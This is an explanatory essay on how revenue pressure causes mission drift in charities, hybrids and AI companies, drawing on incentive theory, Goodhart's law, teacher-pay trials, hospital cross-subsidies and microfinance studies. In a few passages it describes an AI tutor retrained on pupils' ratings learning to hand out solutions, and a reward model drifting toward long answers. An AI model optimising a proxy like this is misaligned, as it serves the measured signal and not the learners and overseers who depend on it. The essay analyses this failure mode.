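# How Revenue Pressure Changes the Aims of Mission-Driven Organisations That Use AI

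## What is mission drift, and how would one recognise it?

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's aims away from its stated purpose, without an open decision to change that purpose. Management scholars first used the term mostly for social enterprises, which try to solve social problems by selling things. The same concern now applies to charities that sell software, public broadcasters that compete for viewers, and AI companies that promise to benefit humanity while raising money from investors.

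A hypothetical charity's charter commits it to improving children's mathematics. It builds an AI tutor and sells it to parents for a monthly fee. Every Monday the staff check only the share of parents who renewed, and nobody tests the pupils. Children who get stuck complain and their parents cancel, so over two years the staff make the tutor give answers sooner. Renewals rise. The charter has not changed, and nobody decided to stop teaching mathematics.

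There is reason to think this would harm the pupils. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand high school students had one of two AI tutors or none. Students with an ordinary chatbot got 48% better grades on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse grades than those students once the chatbot was taken away. A second tutor, with safeguards such as giving hints instead of answers, raised practice grades by 127% but left later exam grades about the same as those of students without AI. Practice grades were a proxy here, meaning a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing that matters. They ranked the two tutors correctly, but showed large gains for both when exam grades fell with one and barely changed with the other.

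### What drift is not

If the charity's trustees vote to replace mathematics with reading, announce the vote and amend the charter, donors and regulators can object before any money is redirected. That may be a bad decision, but it isn't drift. The case is harder when the decision comes after the practice has changed. If staff chase renewals for two years and the trustees then vote to rewrite the charter to describe a "family learning service", the vote formalises drift that happened during those two years.

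A charity that replaces volunteer tutors with software, or starts charging parents, has changed its means but not necessarily its purpose. Many disputes about mission drift are about changes of this kind. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, recall that Muhammad Yunus, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of small loans to the poor, criticised microfinance lenders for becoming for-profit companies. The criticism receded when defenders argued that lenders needed public capital to reach enough poor borrowers. Whether the defenders were right depends on who received loans after the lenders became for-profit.

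An organisation can also fall short while still pursuing its purpose, as the US nonprofit Khan Academy did with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial of the tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Almost every student (96%) messaged it at least once, but the median student used it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for the same practice platform without AI. Khan Academy's leaders conceded that the tutor had been "a non-event" for most students, and they redesigned it to start automatically during practice.

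*Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) defines mission drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. One of its examples of actions at odds with identity is JetBlue, an airline that described its mission as bringing humanity back to air travel but became known for mistreating passengers. If drift instead means no longer pursuing the mission, JetBlue seems to have simply failed at its mission, unless it had stopped trying. The perceptual definition helps to explain why organisations spend so much on managing impressions, but it also implies that a charity with inattentive donors could never drift.

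Varendh-Mansson and colleagues argue that earlier research treated drift as slow, unintended and often recognised only in retrospect, and they object that Grimes and colleagues blur it with strategic change. Defining drift by what an organisation pursues is closer to that earlier usage, though it also includes deliberate changes that managers don't announce.

Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that many organisations have several missions. Where separate units pursue them, one audience may see a shift as faithful and another may see it as a betrayal. Where the missions depend on each other, there may be no clear baseline for judging drift. Their example is a nanotechnology start-up that puts more effort into scientific research, which could mean either that it is neglecting its commercial goal or that it is investing in it. An AI lab that sells models to fund safety research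 is in a similar position. Selling more counts as drift only if the sales no longer serve the research, and outsiders may find that difficult to establish.

### Three places where an objective lives

The stated objective is the purpose written in a charter, statute, certificate of incorporation or tax filing. The operating target is the number that managers ask staff to raise from week to week. Management textbooks have long separated the two. OpenStax's *17.4 Goals or Outcome Statements*, for example, distinguishes official goals, which are usually ambiguous and meant to be widely accepted, from operational ones. Kerr (1975) explained that official goals are vague because almost nobody objects to a general aim such as health care for all, but agreement shrinks once someone specifies where the money will come from. Kerr's larger point was that organisations often reward the behaviour they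 are trying to discourage and fail to reward the behaviour they want.

Mission drift can also show up in an AI system's reward signal or ranking rule, which trustees rarely read. A reward signal is the score a model is trained to raise, and developers often build it from human ratings of the model's answers. Recommender systems instead have a ranking rule, a formula that determines which item a person sees first.

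Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Lawyers can reword a charter while the staff carry on as before. Managers can start judging success by renewals instead of test results without changing the charter or the model. Or engineers can retrain the tutor on pupils' thumbs-up ratings. If pupils give higher ratings to answers that contain the solution, the tutor learns to supply solutions, while the managers go on reviewing test scores every term and believe that nothing has changed. If they notice the problem and correct it, it was just a bug, but if they let it stand for years, the organisation is in practice pursuing a different aim.

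Product testing links the operating target to the system's behaviour even when nobody retrains a model. Khan Academy describes its procedure in *How Khan Academy Is Building a Better AI Tutor* (2026). Its staff compare each new version of the tutor, Khanmigo, with the current one, and adopt the change if the probability of a better result exceeds 0.95 and no "guardrail" measure suffers. A main measure is next-item correctness, which is whether the student solves the next problem on the same skill without help. The guardrails include how often the tutor gives the answer away. Khan Academy ran roughly 20 substantive tests in six months, and the small gains add up. If renewals replaced next-item correctness as a main measure and the guardrails were removed, the same procedure would gradually produce a different tutor.

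### The organisations and their payers

A nonprofit can earn a surplus but cannot pay it to the people who control it. A charity is a nonprofit whose purpose the law recognises as a public benefit. A public broadcaster works under a remit set by a statute or charter, usually with some public money. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code, its managers must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit.

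A "hybrid organisation" is one that, whatever its legal form, pursues a social purpose and earns a substantial part of its income by selling goods or services. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) attributes the difficulty of running a hybrid to its governance, because the board must answer for both social and commercial performance, and to several parties at once. Hybrids are more common than the term suggests. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) lists the brewer Carlsberg, the *Guardian* newspaper and IKEA among businesses that nonprofit bodies own or control. It places the AI company Anthropic, a benefit corporation with a charitable trust in its governance, in the same group.

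The sources of income differ in who pays and what that payer is after.

| Income | What the payer wants |
|---|---|
| Donations | Progress on the cause, and some visible sign of it |
| Public funding | A remit fulfilled for the whole public, without scandal |
| Subscriptions | A service worth renewing next month |
| Advertising | The attention of people who might buy something |
| Licensing | Content or technology that the licensee can use in its own products |
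| Equity | Shares that rise in value or pay dividends |

Of the groups that pay, subscribers overlap most with the people the mission serves, but the two can still differ. For example, parents pay for the tutor that teaches their children. Payers can also reward only the work they can see, which favours the parts that somebody measures.

### Why the law stops nonprofits from paying out their surplus

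Lawyers call the rule against paying out a surplus the nondistribution constraint. In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the leading economic explanation of it, which he called "contract failure". In some trades, buyers cannot judge what they are getting. Suppose parents pay 10 dollars a month for tutoring. Good tutoring costs 8 dollars to provide, poor tutoring costs 3, and parents can't tell them apart. The owner of a company gains 5 dollars per child per month by providing the poor kind. The manager of a charity could save the same 5 dollars but couldn't take it home, so they have less reason to cheat. Parents who understand this have reason to prefer the charity.

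AI tutoring seems to fit Hansmann's conditions well. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, students who used AI in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, including high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. If pupils misjudge what they have learned, their parents probably do too.

Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argued that the theory conflates donors with customers and helps to explain only nonprofits that depend on donations. If so, it does not help to explain a tutor funded by subscriptions. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) argues that nonprofit managers have a motive to cut quality even without a share of the savings, because they want leisure as well as income and poor work takes less effort. It adds that untrustworthy providers can adopt the nonprofit form at least as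 easily as honest ones, which makes the form a weak signal of trustworthiness.

Hwang and Lund instead ask why some nonprofits thrive in trades such as beer and furniture, where buyers can judge quality well. They propose that a purpose directs and motivates staff, and so partly replaces the monitoring that shareholders provide in an ordinary company. If they are right, drift is more dangerous for a nonprofit than Hansmann's account implies, because it weakens the purpose that kept managers in line.

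Even if Hansmann was right, the constraint removes only one motive. The charity's managers can't keep the 5 dollars for themselves, but they can spend it on a larger staff or the next product, and renewals pay for both. A nonprofit can therefore fully obey the constraint and still drift from its mission.

### Four tests

*Has the organisation reworded its purpose?* This is the easiest sign to check, because filings are dated. US nonprofits with tax-exempt status must describe their mission or main activities in a tax return. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, collected OpenAI's wording for 2016 to 2024 and noted that the tax authority can use it to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its mission. Ebrahim, in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* (2026), noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" in the filing for 2024. A changed word is a reason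 to investigate further, since it may record drift that has already happened, but it may also be part of an open decision or just a minor edit. Rewording can even be part of an attempt to correct drift. Facebook rewrote its mission statement after public anger over its handling of personal data, and Grimes and colleagues read this as part of an effort to bring its conduct back into line with its identity. The imaginary tutoring charity passes this test because its charter never changed.

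*Have money and staff moved?* Tremblay Boire (2014) defines drift as the diversion of resources and activities, and distinguishes drift in programmes from drift in administration. Budgets are harder to misrepresent than mission statements, but they don't show whether a move was for the worse. Tremblay Boire argues from a pilot study of 52 Canadian charities that the conditions that make drift more likely can also produce good changes of mission. Budgets also don't show when the same staff start doing different work. The tutoring charity may keep the same six engineers but move them from explaining fractions to preventing cancellations.

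*Does the operating target depart from the purpose?* Every target does to some degree, since every target is a proxy, so a more useful question is whether staff could raise the number while the purpose suffered. They plainly could if the target were renewals. Whether a student answers the next question correctly is a much closer measure of learning, but it covers only one skill in one session. Oreopoulos and Low mention a companion experiment in a single class, where AI help improved accuracy on the next question, but the effects on a short test a week later were positive but small and imprecise. This test is hard to apply in practice because outsiders seldom see internal targets. Even when managers track a sound target, the engineers may not have trained the model towards it.

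*Has the organisation given something up for its purpose?* It might have turned down revenue or held back a product it could have sold. Such a choice is stronger evidence than anything the organisation says about its purpose, but an organisation whose income and purpose have never conflicted has had no chance to make one. A single sacrifice made when money was plentiful is also a poor guide to whether it would make another. And outsiders can mistake good business for sacrifice. Khanmigo withholds answers, which may well reduce its use among pupils who would rather have them. But parents pay the 4 dollars a month, and Khan Academy's *For parents* page advertises the withholding as a selling point. To tell whether Khan Academy withholds answers on principle or as marketing, one would need a case in which parents wanted the answers too.

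## How does a source of income change what an organisation pursues?

Suppose parents wanted the answers, and some cancelled because the tutor withheld them. The charity could change the tutor without any of its staff becoming greedy. Parents could gain a say because the charity can't replace their money. A bonus for renewals could lead staff to spend less time on teaching. Renewals could stop reflecting how much pupils learn. Or the charity could keep hiring and promoting people who are good at raising revenue until few other staff remain. These mechanisms often operate together, but they have different remedies, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

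### Payers who are hard to replace gain a say

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that organisations depend on outsiders for money and supplies, which lets those outsiders constrain what they do. This argument, which became known as resource dependence theory, borrows its idea of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson. Davis and Cobb explain in *Resource Dependence Theory* (2009) that A has power over B to the extent that A controls something B values and can't get elsewhere. AcaWiki's summary of Pfeffer and Salancik's book lists three things that determine dependence: how important the resource is, how concentrated control of it is, and how much discretion its holders have over who gets it.

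How concentrated the income is greatly affects how much influence each funder has. If 10,000 parents each pay the tutoring charity 10 dollars a month, one unhappy parent can withdraw only 10 dollars. A foundation that gives the same 100,000 dollars a month can ask for a meeting. Parents have power only as a group, and the charity learns what they think mostly from the renewal rate.

Giving a funder influence over an organisation's work doesn't always change the organisation's aims. In 1998 the University of California, Berkeley, accepted a $25 million research contract from the drug company Novartis. According to the economist Burton Weisbrod's *The Pitfalls of Profits* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2004), Novartis got the right of first bid on the plant biology department's research, including federally funded work, and seats on the department's research review committee. After a two-year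 review, scholars from Michigan State University advised universities to avoid such agreements, but found no evidence that the deal had tainted the research.

Managers can also resist pressure from funders. Davis and Cobb rank the options by how much independence the organisation gives up. It gives up least by finding alternative suppliers, followed by joining associations and forming alliances. Inviting the payer onto the board gives up more, because the organisation trades some control for support, and a merger gives up the most. For a charity, this suggests looking for a second large funder before offering the first one a board seat.

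The theory is plausible, but its early evidence was weak. Davis and Cobb point out that Pfeffer and Salancik correlated figures for whole industries, which may reveal little about individual firms. For instance, Pfeffer and Salancik's book reported a pattern in how often competitors shared directors, although US law had banned the practice since 1914. The industry categories were probably so broad that they grouped drug companies with paint makers. *More than a Metaphor* (2013) addresses the complaint that the theory had become little more than an appealing metaphor, and cites Pfeffer himself for it.

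### Measured work displaces unmeasured work

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why employers so often pay a fixed wage when they could reward results. In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and how much the worker minds the effort depends only on the total. The employer can measure the result of only one task. The wage is αx + β, where x is the measured result, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed payment. The worker doesn't mind a certain amount of work, so the employer gets some effort even without a bonus.

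If the bonus rate α is zero, the worker gains nothing by favouring either task and is willing to split the hours as the employer asks. If α is positive, the worker puts every hour into the measured task, because both tasks are equally tiring but only the measured one earns a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, so the best bonus rate is zero, however accurate the measurement and even if the worker doesn't mind risk. In one of their examples, a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's attention to detail.

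The result is less extreme when the tasks are not perfect substitutes. The best bonus rate is then a fraction whose numerator is B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder each task becomes as the worker puts more effort into the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task becomes as the worker puts more effort into it. The bonus should be smaller if the tasks compete for the worker's energy (C₁₂ is positive) and larger if doing one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative).

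A charity can create the same incentive without paying anyone a bonus. If it gives more staff to the teams that raise renewals but not to the teams that improve lessons, people will notice which work it rewards.

To get a sense of the size of the effect, suppose staff have 100 hours a week and spend *a* hours on learning and *b* hours on renewals. This example is looser than Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because the staff care about both tasks. They value the result as 10√a + 10√b, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before, and they split their time equally.

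If a bonus doubles the weight staff give to renewals and leaves the weight they give to learning unchanged, they maximise 10√a + 20√b, where a is the hours spent on learning and b the hours spent on renewals. At the best split, one more hour must add the same amount on either task, so 5/√a = 10/√b, which gives b = 4a. Out of 100 hours, the split moves from 50/50 to 20 on learning and 80 on renewals. If the mission's output is 10√a, it falls from 70.7 to 44.7, or by 37%.

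Next suppose that each hour spent on renewals also yields half an hour's worth of learning, perhaps because staff win parents over by showing them what their children got wrong. Output is now 10√(a + b/2). With the same two splits of hours, it falls by only 11%, from 86.6 to 77.5. The same bonus reduces output by less than a third as much as before, because what parents pay for is closer to the charity's purpose.

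Two randomised trials of performance pay for teachers suggest that this link also matters in practice. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 Kenyan primary schools. In 50 of them, teachers could win prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary if their pupils did well on district exams. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes, but not significantly on other exams. Teachers held more test preparation sessions, but did not come to school more often or set more homework. About two-thirds of the gain in scores under the prize formula came from getting more pupils to sit the exams, since the formula gave absent pupils very low scores. The gains did not last after the prizes ended.

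*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) found nearly the opposite in rural schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Teachers earned bonuses, averaging 3% of annual pay, when their pupils improved on independently administered tests. After two years, pupils scored 0.28 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.16 higher in language. They also did better on conceptual questions and in subjects that carried no bonus. A five-year follow-up, *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011), reported gains of 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language for pupils whose teachers were eligible for individual bonuses for all five years.

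The tests may explain part of the difference, because the Kenyan exams were almost all multiple-choice and coaching helps with those. This is a guess, since the trials also differed in country, prizes and schools. Neither trial found that pupils did worse on what the prizes ignored, although the 37% fall in the example suggests they would. One reason may be that the Kenyan teachers, who were absent about 20% of the time, had time to spare, so extra preparation sessions did not have to replace lessons. Displacement should be worse in an organisation whose staff are already busy.

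### A target can stop measuring the purpose

So far the bonus has changed only the hours, and renewals still mean what they did before. Goodhart's law concerns a change in the measure itself. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) trace that version to Keith Hoskin and credit Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. Strathern's paper, *'Improving ratings'*, was about audits of British universities, which focused more on how the universities provided for teaching than on what students learned.

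David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes them. All four could affect the tutoring charity.

- *Regressional:* the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone. The version of the tutor with the best renewals is probably good, but it may also have been on sale just before exams.
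- *Extremal:* the relationship holds in the usual range and fails beyond it. Parents who stay for a year may be pleased with their child's progress, but a tutor that almost nobody ever cancels may have made children unable to work without it.
- *Causal:* something else produces both the proxy and the goal. Keen parents renew and also help with homework, so a discount that raises renewals teaches nobody anything. Similarly, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that an AI model which learns to favour long answers, because informative answers tend to be long, may produce length without quality.
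- *Adversarial:* somebody manipulates the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who passed pupils the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve a performance rating.

The familiar wording of Goodhart's law is too strong. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. They model pursuing the proxy as keeping only the outcomes where M exceeds a threshold, then raising that threshold. If G and ξ both follow a bell curve and G varies more, the correlation between M and G among the remaining outcomes falls towards zero, but the average value of G keeps rising. They call this case benign. For example, if G and ξ are independent and G has three times the variance, raising the threshold by one point raises the average value of G by about three-quarters of a point.

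The outcome is very different when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are much more common than under a bell curve. In one example, large discrepancies tend to occur when the goal's value is low, and selecting for ever higher M pushes the goal down to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise concludes that optimising a proxy harder can become harmful when the errors have heavy enough tails.

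A manager will never know the shape of these distributions, but can often see how staff could raise a number without doing the real work. The charity could raise renewals by making it hard to cancel. In the worked example, this would reduce the half hour of learning that comes with each hour spent on renewals. If that half hour shrank to a tenth of an hour, output at the 20/80 split would fall from 77.5 to 52.9. So a number that was a reasonable guide when the board chose it can become a poor one, even if staff divide their hours the same way.

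### People who raise revenue replace those who don't

Income also affects who works at an organisation. Suppose the charity has 20 managers, ten of whom care most about teaching. Each year two of those ten leave, and the board replaces them with the applicants with the best record on renewals. After five years the board has replaced all ten, without any manager changing their views.

Competition can also change what a whole field pursues. If several charities offer tutoring and those with the most revenue expand fastest, they will end up teaching most of the pupils, even if every charity keeps its own approach.

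Trials of bonuses can easily miss this. In Kenya, the prize formula counted only pupils who had enrolled before the programme started, and only teachers already employed at the schools could win. Glewwe and colleagues explain that these rules were there to stop teachers from changing schools, and schools from recruiting strong pupils, in pursuit of prizes. The rules made the experiment cleaner, but ordinary employers don't have them.

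There is little direct evidence. Drawing on studies of hundreds of US hospitals, Weisbrod reports that nonprofit hospitals facing more competition shifted their chief executives from fixed pay towards bonuses, which employers typically tie to financial results. Weisbrod expected social goals to suffer but wrote that more research was needed. ICNL's *The Nonprofit Paradox* describes nonprofits that compete with companies for government contracts and adopt the companies' management models, including a close focus on the bottom line. Both accounts show nonprofits copying their rivals' methods, but they support selection only indirectly because they don't cover who was promoted or which organisations closed.

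Some evidence also suggests that competition hasn't made nonprofits and companies the same. Weisbrod cites research showing that nonprofit dialysis centres give longer sessions than for-profit ones and have lower death rates, after adjusting for how ill the patients are. The federal government pays at both kinds of centre, so the difference can't come from who pays. However, nonprofit hospitals provide only slightly more free care than for-profit ones.

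### When earned income serves the purpose

Many nonprofits rely on sales at least as much as on donations and grants, and *The Undivided Self* notes that this is not new. The best argument for relying on sales is cross-subsidy, where one activity funds another. James (1982), in *How nonprofits grow*, modelled nonprofits that must break even and can't compel anyone to pay, and found that they typically take on activities they don't care about to fund the ones they do. Critics of the YMCA, a US charity with a large chain of gyms, complain that it has moved into rich neighbourhoods. The YMCA replies that its upscale branches often subsidise memberships for poorer families. Microfinance lenders made a similar argument when they sought investors.

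Whether this works depends partly on where the money goes. In the worked example, the bonus left 20 hours for learning instead of 50. Suppose the extra renewals pay for more staff, who also spend only 20% of their time on learning. The charity would need 250 staff hours in total, up from 100, to get back to 50 hours of learning. If the board instead hires people who only teach, 30 extra hours are enough. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a related conclusion, that employers should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, and reserve the stronger incentives for the first.

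Hospitals provide an unusually good test of cross-subsidy, in which profitable services pay for unprofitable ones. David and Lindrooth's *Do Hospitals Cross Subsidize?* examined general hospitals in Arizona and Colorado before and after specialist heart hospitals opened nearby and competed for their profitable patients. The most exposed hospitals cut psychiatric, substance-abuse and trauma care, which usually lose money. This suggests that heart surgery had been paying for these services. A later version, *Do Hospitals Cross-Subsidize?*, put the cut at about one such admission for every four heart admissions that a hospital stood to lose.

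The finding also shows the risk of relying on a cross-subsidy. The same hospitals responded by admitting more neurosurgery patients, who are highly profitable. Their unprofitable services depended on profits from elsewhere and shrank when those profits fell, while the profitable services grew. However, *The Effects of Cardiac Specialty Hospitals on the Cost and Quality* (Barro, Huckman and Kessler, 2005) found that spending on heart care was lower in the markets heart hospitals entered, without clearly worse results for patients.

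Earned income can also reduce a charity's dependence on donors. A charity that covers its costs from fees can refuse a large gift with conditions attached. Weisbrod still wanted nonprofits to avoid commercial activities that distract them from unprofitable work, and proposed stronger tax incentives for small, unrestricted gifts. Jones (2007), in *The Multiple Sources of Mission Drift*, examined Weisbrod's argument and concluded that commercial ventures are one of several sources of mission drift, and not the most threatening one.

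Some nonprofits may get better at combining business and social aims. Worth's *How Non-Profits Can Use Business as a Force for Good* describes 14 years of applications to a Canadian funder from nonprofits that wanted to start selling services. Over time, the applicants tied their commercial plans more closely to their social goals. That is encouraging, but applicants have a reason to describe their plans in the way a funder likes.

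### What each kind of income rewards

The main types of income differ in what an organisation must do to get more of them, and in how closely that work matches its purpose.

| Income | What brings in more | When this serves the purpose | What goes unrewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | More people joining and fewer cancelling | Subscribers can judge quality | People who can't pay, and benefits that appear late |
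| Advertising | More attention from people whom advertisers want to reach | Useful material also holds attention | Solving someone's problem quickly |
| Grants | Meeting the criteria of a few funders | Funders share the purpose and check results | Work that funders dislike or can't see |
| Equity | Growth and expected profit | Serving people well is also profitable | Services that lose money |

Subscribers can punish an organisation for straying from its mission. In 1997 the American Medical Association agreed to endorse heating pads and humidifiers made by Sunbeam, an appliance company, hoping to earn millions of dollars. According to Weisbrod, more than 2,700 members resigned, which cost the association over $1 million in dues, and the chief executive lost their job. Those members could read about the deal in the news, but parents can't see learning in the same way, and they may cancel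 the better tutor because it is more frustrating to use.

When advertising funds a service, advertisers pay for it instead of its users. A tutor that explains fractions in ten minutes has less attention to sell than one that takes an hour, even if pupils and their parents prefer the quicker one. Users can still leave, which somewhat limits how far the tutor can stretch a lesson, but they don't get a bill that would prompt them to consider whether the hour was worth it.

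A charity that gives up selling and relies on grants still faces financial pressure. ProPublica found that more than 1,000 US charities removed or softened language about race, inequity and disadvantaged groups in the mission statements they filed in 2025. President Trump had ordered officials to root out diversity programmes that the administration considered illegal, which exposed charities to investigations and funding cuts. Dependence on government money can't be the whole explanation, since about half of these charities reported receiving none. BrightSpark, a Seattle childcare charity that got more than a quarter of its revenue from federal grants, kept the word "anti-racist". Several of the charities that changed their wording said that their work had stayed the same, in which case only their stated aims changed.

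Equity investors pay in advance, so they can't cancel next month as a subscriber can. Their influence comes from any votes attached to their shares and from the organisation's need to raise money again. Hospitals give a rough indication of what investor ownership encourages. After adjusting for differences between hospitals and markets, a study reported by Healthcare Dive found that for-profit hospitals were 31.5% more likely to offer a profitable service than an unprofitable one, compared with 27.3% for nonprofit hospitals and 22.2% for government ones. Nonprofit hospitals have no shareholders and still fell about halfway between the other two, so investor pressure can explain only part of the preference for profitable work.

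## When did earlier organisations that mixed charity and business drift?

The best data on this question comes from microfinance, where lenders make small loans, usually without collateral, to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Many of these lenders set out to cover their costs from interest so that they could lend to the poor without donations. If pursuing profit makes them drift, they will probably move towards richer clients, because a large loan earns more interest than a small one and takes little more work to arrange.

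### Did lenders leave poor borrowers?

*Financial Performance and Outreach* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2007) compared 124 lenders in 49 countries and sorted them by how they lend. Individual lenders sign an ordinary contract with each borrower. Solidarity lenders lend to groups of three to ten borrowers who must cover each other's missed payments. In a village bank, each branch is one large group that partly governs itself.

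| | Individual lenders | Solidarity lenders | Village banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lenders | 56 | 48 | 20 |
| Average loan | $1,220 | $431 | $149 |
| Women among borrowers | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Return on assets | 1% | −5% | −8% |
| Subsidised share of funding | 11% | 28% | over a third |

Individual lenders made the largest loans, served the fewest women and were the only type with a positive average return, which suggests a trade-off between profit and reaching the poor. But individual lenders that covered more of their costs made smaller loans relative to national income and lent to more women. Among solidarity lenders and village banks, covering costs had no significant link with loan size. Growth looked more worrying than profit, since the bigger individual and solidarity lenders made larger loans and served fewer women.

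The data contain one observation per lender, mostly from 2002, so they can't show whether any lender changed its aims. Big lenders may have drifted as they grew, or they may have served better-off people from the start and grown because of it. Cull and colleagues present their results as associations. They chose lenders partly for the quality of their accounts, and expected the trade-offs to be sharper among lenders outside the sample.

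Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, followed 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008, usually for about four years each. Adjusted for purchasing power, the average loan was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although average income in developing countries roughly doubled over the whole period. Lending to groups and in rural areas became more common, but fewer lenders reported a preference for lending to women. Mersland and Strøm concluded that the industry as a whole had not drifted, but acknowledged that the average loan may have shrunk because lenders with smaller loans entered the data later. In one of their regressions, which held profit, costs and other factors constant, the typical lender's loans grew as the lender aged.

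Their explanation for the lack of drift begins with a bank's accounts. If deposits and risk are left out, the average loan must be L = (p + c)/m, where p is the profit per client, c is the cost of serving a client and m is the interest margin on each dollar lent. With a margin of 20 cents and a cost of $40 per client, the lender breaks even on loans of $200 and needs loans of $300 to earn $20 per client. If it cuts the cost per client to $20, it can earn the same $20 on loans of $200.

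The regressions fit this account. Loans were larger where profit per client or cost per client was higher, and cost had about 1.6 times the effect of profit when Mersland and Strøm put both on a common scale. So demands for profit may well have pushed lenders towards richer clients while falling costs pushed them back towards poorer ones. Larger loans also raise profit per client, which explains some of this association. To deal with that, Mersland and Strøm predicted profit and cost from earlier years' figures and national economic data, but they concede that the national data were weak predictors.

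### What average loan size misses

Both studies rely mainly on average loan size to judge how poor the clients are. Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On mission drift in microfinance institutions*, explain why this average can rise without mission drift. Borrowers who repay reliably can qualify for larger loans, and a lender may take on richer clients to subsidise poorer ones. Armendáriz and Szafarz call it drift only when richer clients crowd out the poor.

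A researcher who sees only that a lender's average loan has grown can't tell whether the lender added larger borrowers or replaced poor clients with them. Suppose a lender has 1,000 poor clients who each borrow $100. If it adds 200 shopkeepers who each borrow $1,000, the average loan rises from $100 to $250 without any poor client losing a loan. If it instead replaces 167 of its poor clients with shopkeepers, the average also rises to about $250.

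Comparisons between lenders have a similar problem. In 2007 the average loan was $188 at BRAC, a Bangladeshi organisation whose stated mission is to reduce poverty, and $199 at Spandana, an Indian company that aimed to be a leading provider of financial services. Armendáriz and Szafarz doubt that the $11 gap could show that Spandana had drifted. They also point out that a lender in a region with few very poor people may appear to have abandoned them. Mersland and Strøm suggest that future studies look at the average loan to new customers or the share of clients below a poverty line.

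Loan size also doesn't show how much a lender charges. In the example above, the lender needed a loan of $300 to earn $20 from a client who cost $40 to serve. If it tripled its margin to 60 cents on the dollar, it could earn the same $20 on a loan of $100. A researcher could take the smaller average loan as a sign that the lender was reaching poorer people, when it was charging borrowers three times as much for each dollar they borrowed.

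### The Compartamos share sale

The most bitter dispute in microfinance was about price. Compartamos began in Mexico in 1990 as a grant-funded charity and later became a company, then a bank. In April 2007 its owners sold about 30% of the shares to the public. Investors sought 13 times as many shares as were on sale, according to CGAP, an organisation that supports financial services for the poor and had given Compartamos grants. NextBillion's *Microlending* put the owners' proceeds at $467 million. The money went to them rather than to the bank because they were selling shares they already held (*Oferta Pública Inicial de Banco Compartamos*, 2007).

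Compartamos's owners had paid about $6 million for their shares between 1998 and 2000. Stanford Social Innovation Review (2008) reported that investors had earned roughly 100% a year for eight years. It also reported that borrowers routinely paid more than 100% a year in interest and charges, compared with an average of 31% at microlenders worldwide. The Star Tribune (2008) gave a lower figure for Compartamos's borrowers, at least 79%.

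Muhammad Yunus objected that microcredit was meant to fight the money lender, "not to become the money lender", according to NextBillion's *Yunus Blasts Compartamos*. Alex Counts, president of the Grameen Foundation, complained that poor clients had generated the profits but got no share of them. Compartamos replied that large profits were the best way for microfinance to help the poor. The scale of demand partly supported the lenders' usual argument for seeking investors. *Microfinance's success sets off a debate in Mexico* cites a Deutsche Bank estimate that worldwide demand for microfinance loans was about $250 billion, ten times what lenders had supplied.

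Organisations with a public purpose owned about two-thirds of the bank before the sale. CGAP (2007) lists the original charity as the largest owner, with 39.2% of the shares. A fund run by ACCION, a US microfinance network, held 18.1%, and the World Bank's private-sector arm held 10.6%. Directors and managers held 23.7%, so some individuals did become rich, but Mersland and Strøm's statement that the sale made a handful of people a fortune of $450 million is misleading.

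Despite the anger at Compartamos, it is hard to judge whether it drifted. Armendáriz and Szafarz record its main mission as creating development opportunities, which is vague enough to fit either side's account. Compartamos made the decision to sell shares openly. The high interest rates came before the sale and helped to make the shares valuable, so the sale can't have caused them, although the hope of a sale might have. A record of Compartamos choosing to keep rates high when it could have afforded to cut them would be stronger evidence of drift. CGAP was also concerned that the new shareholders might make it harder for the bank to put clients first when it had to choose who got the money.

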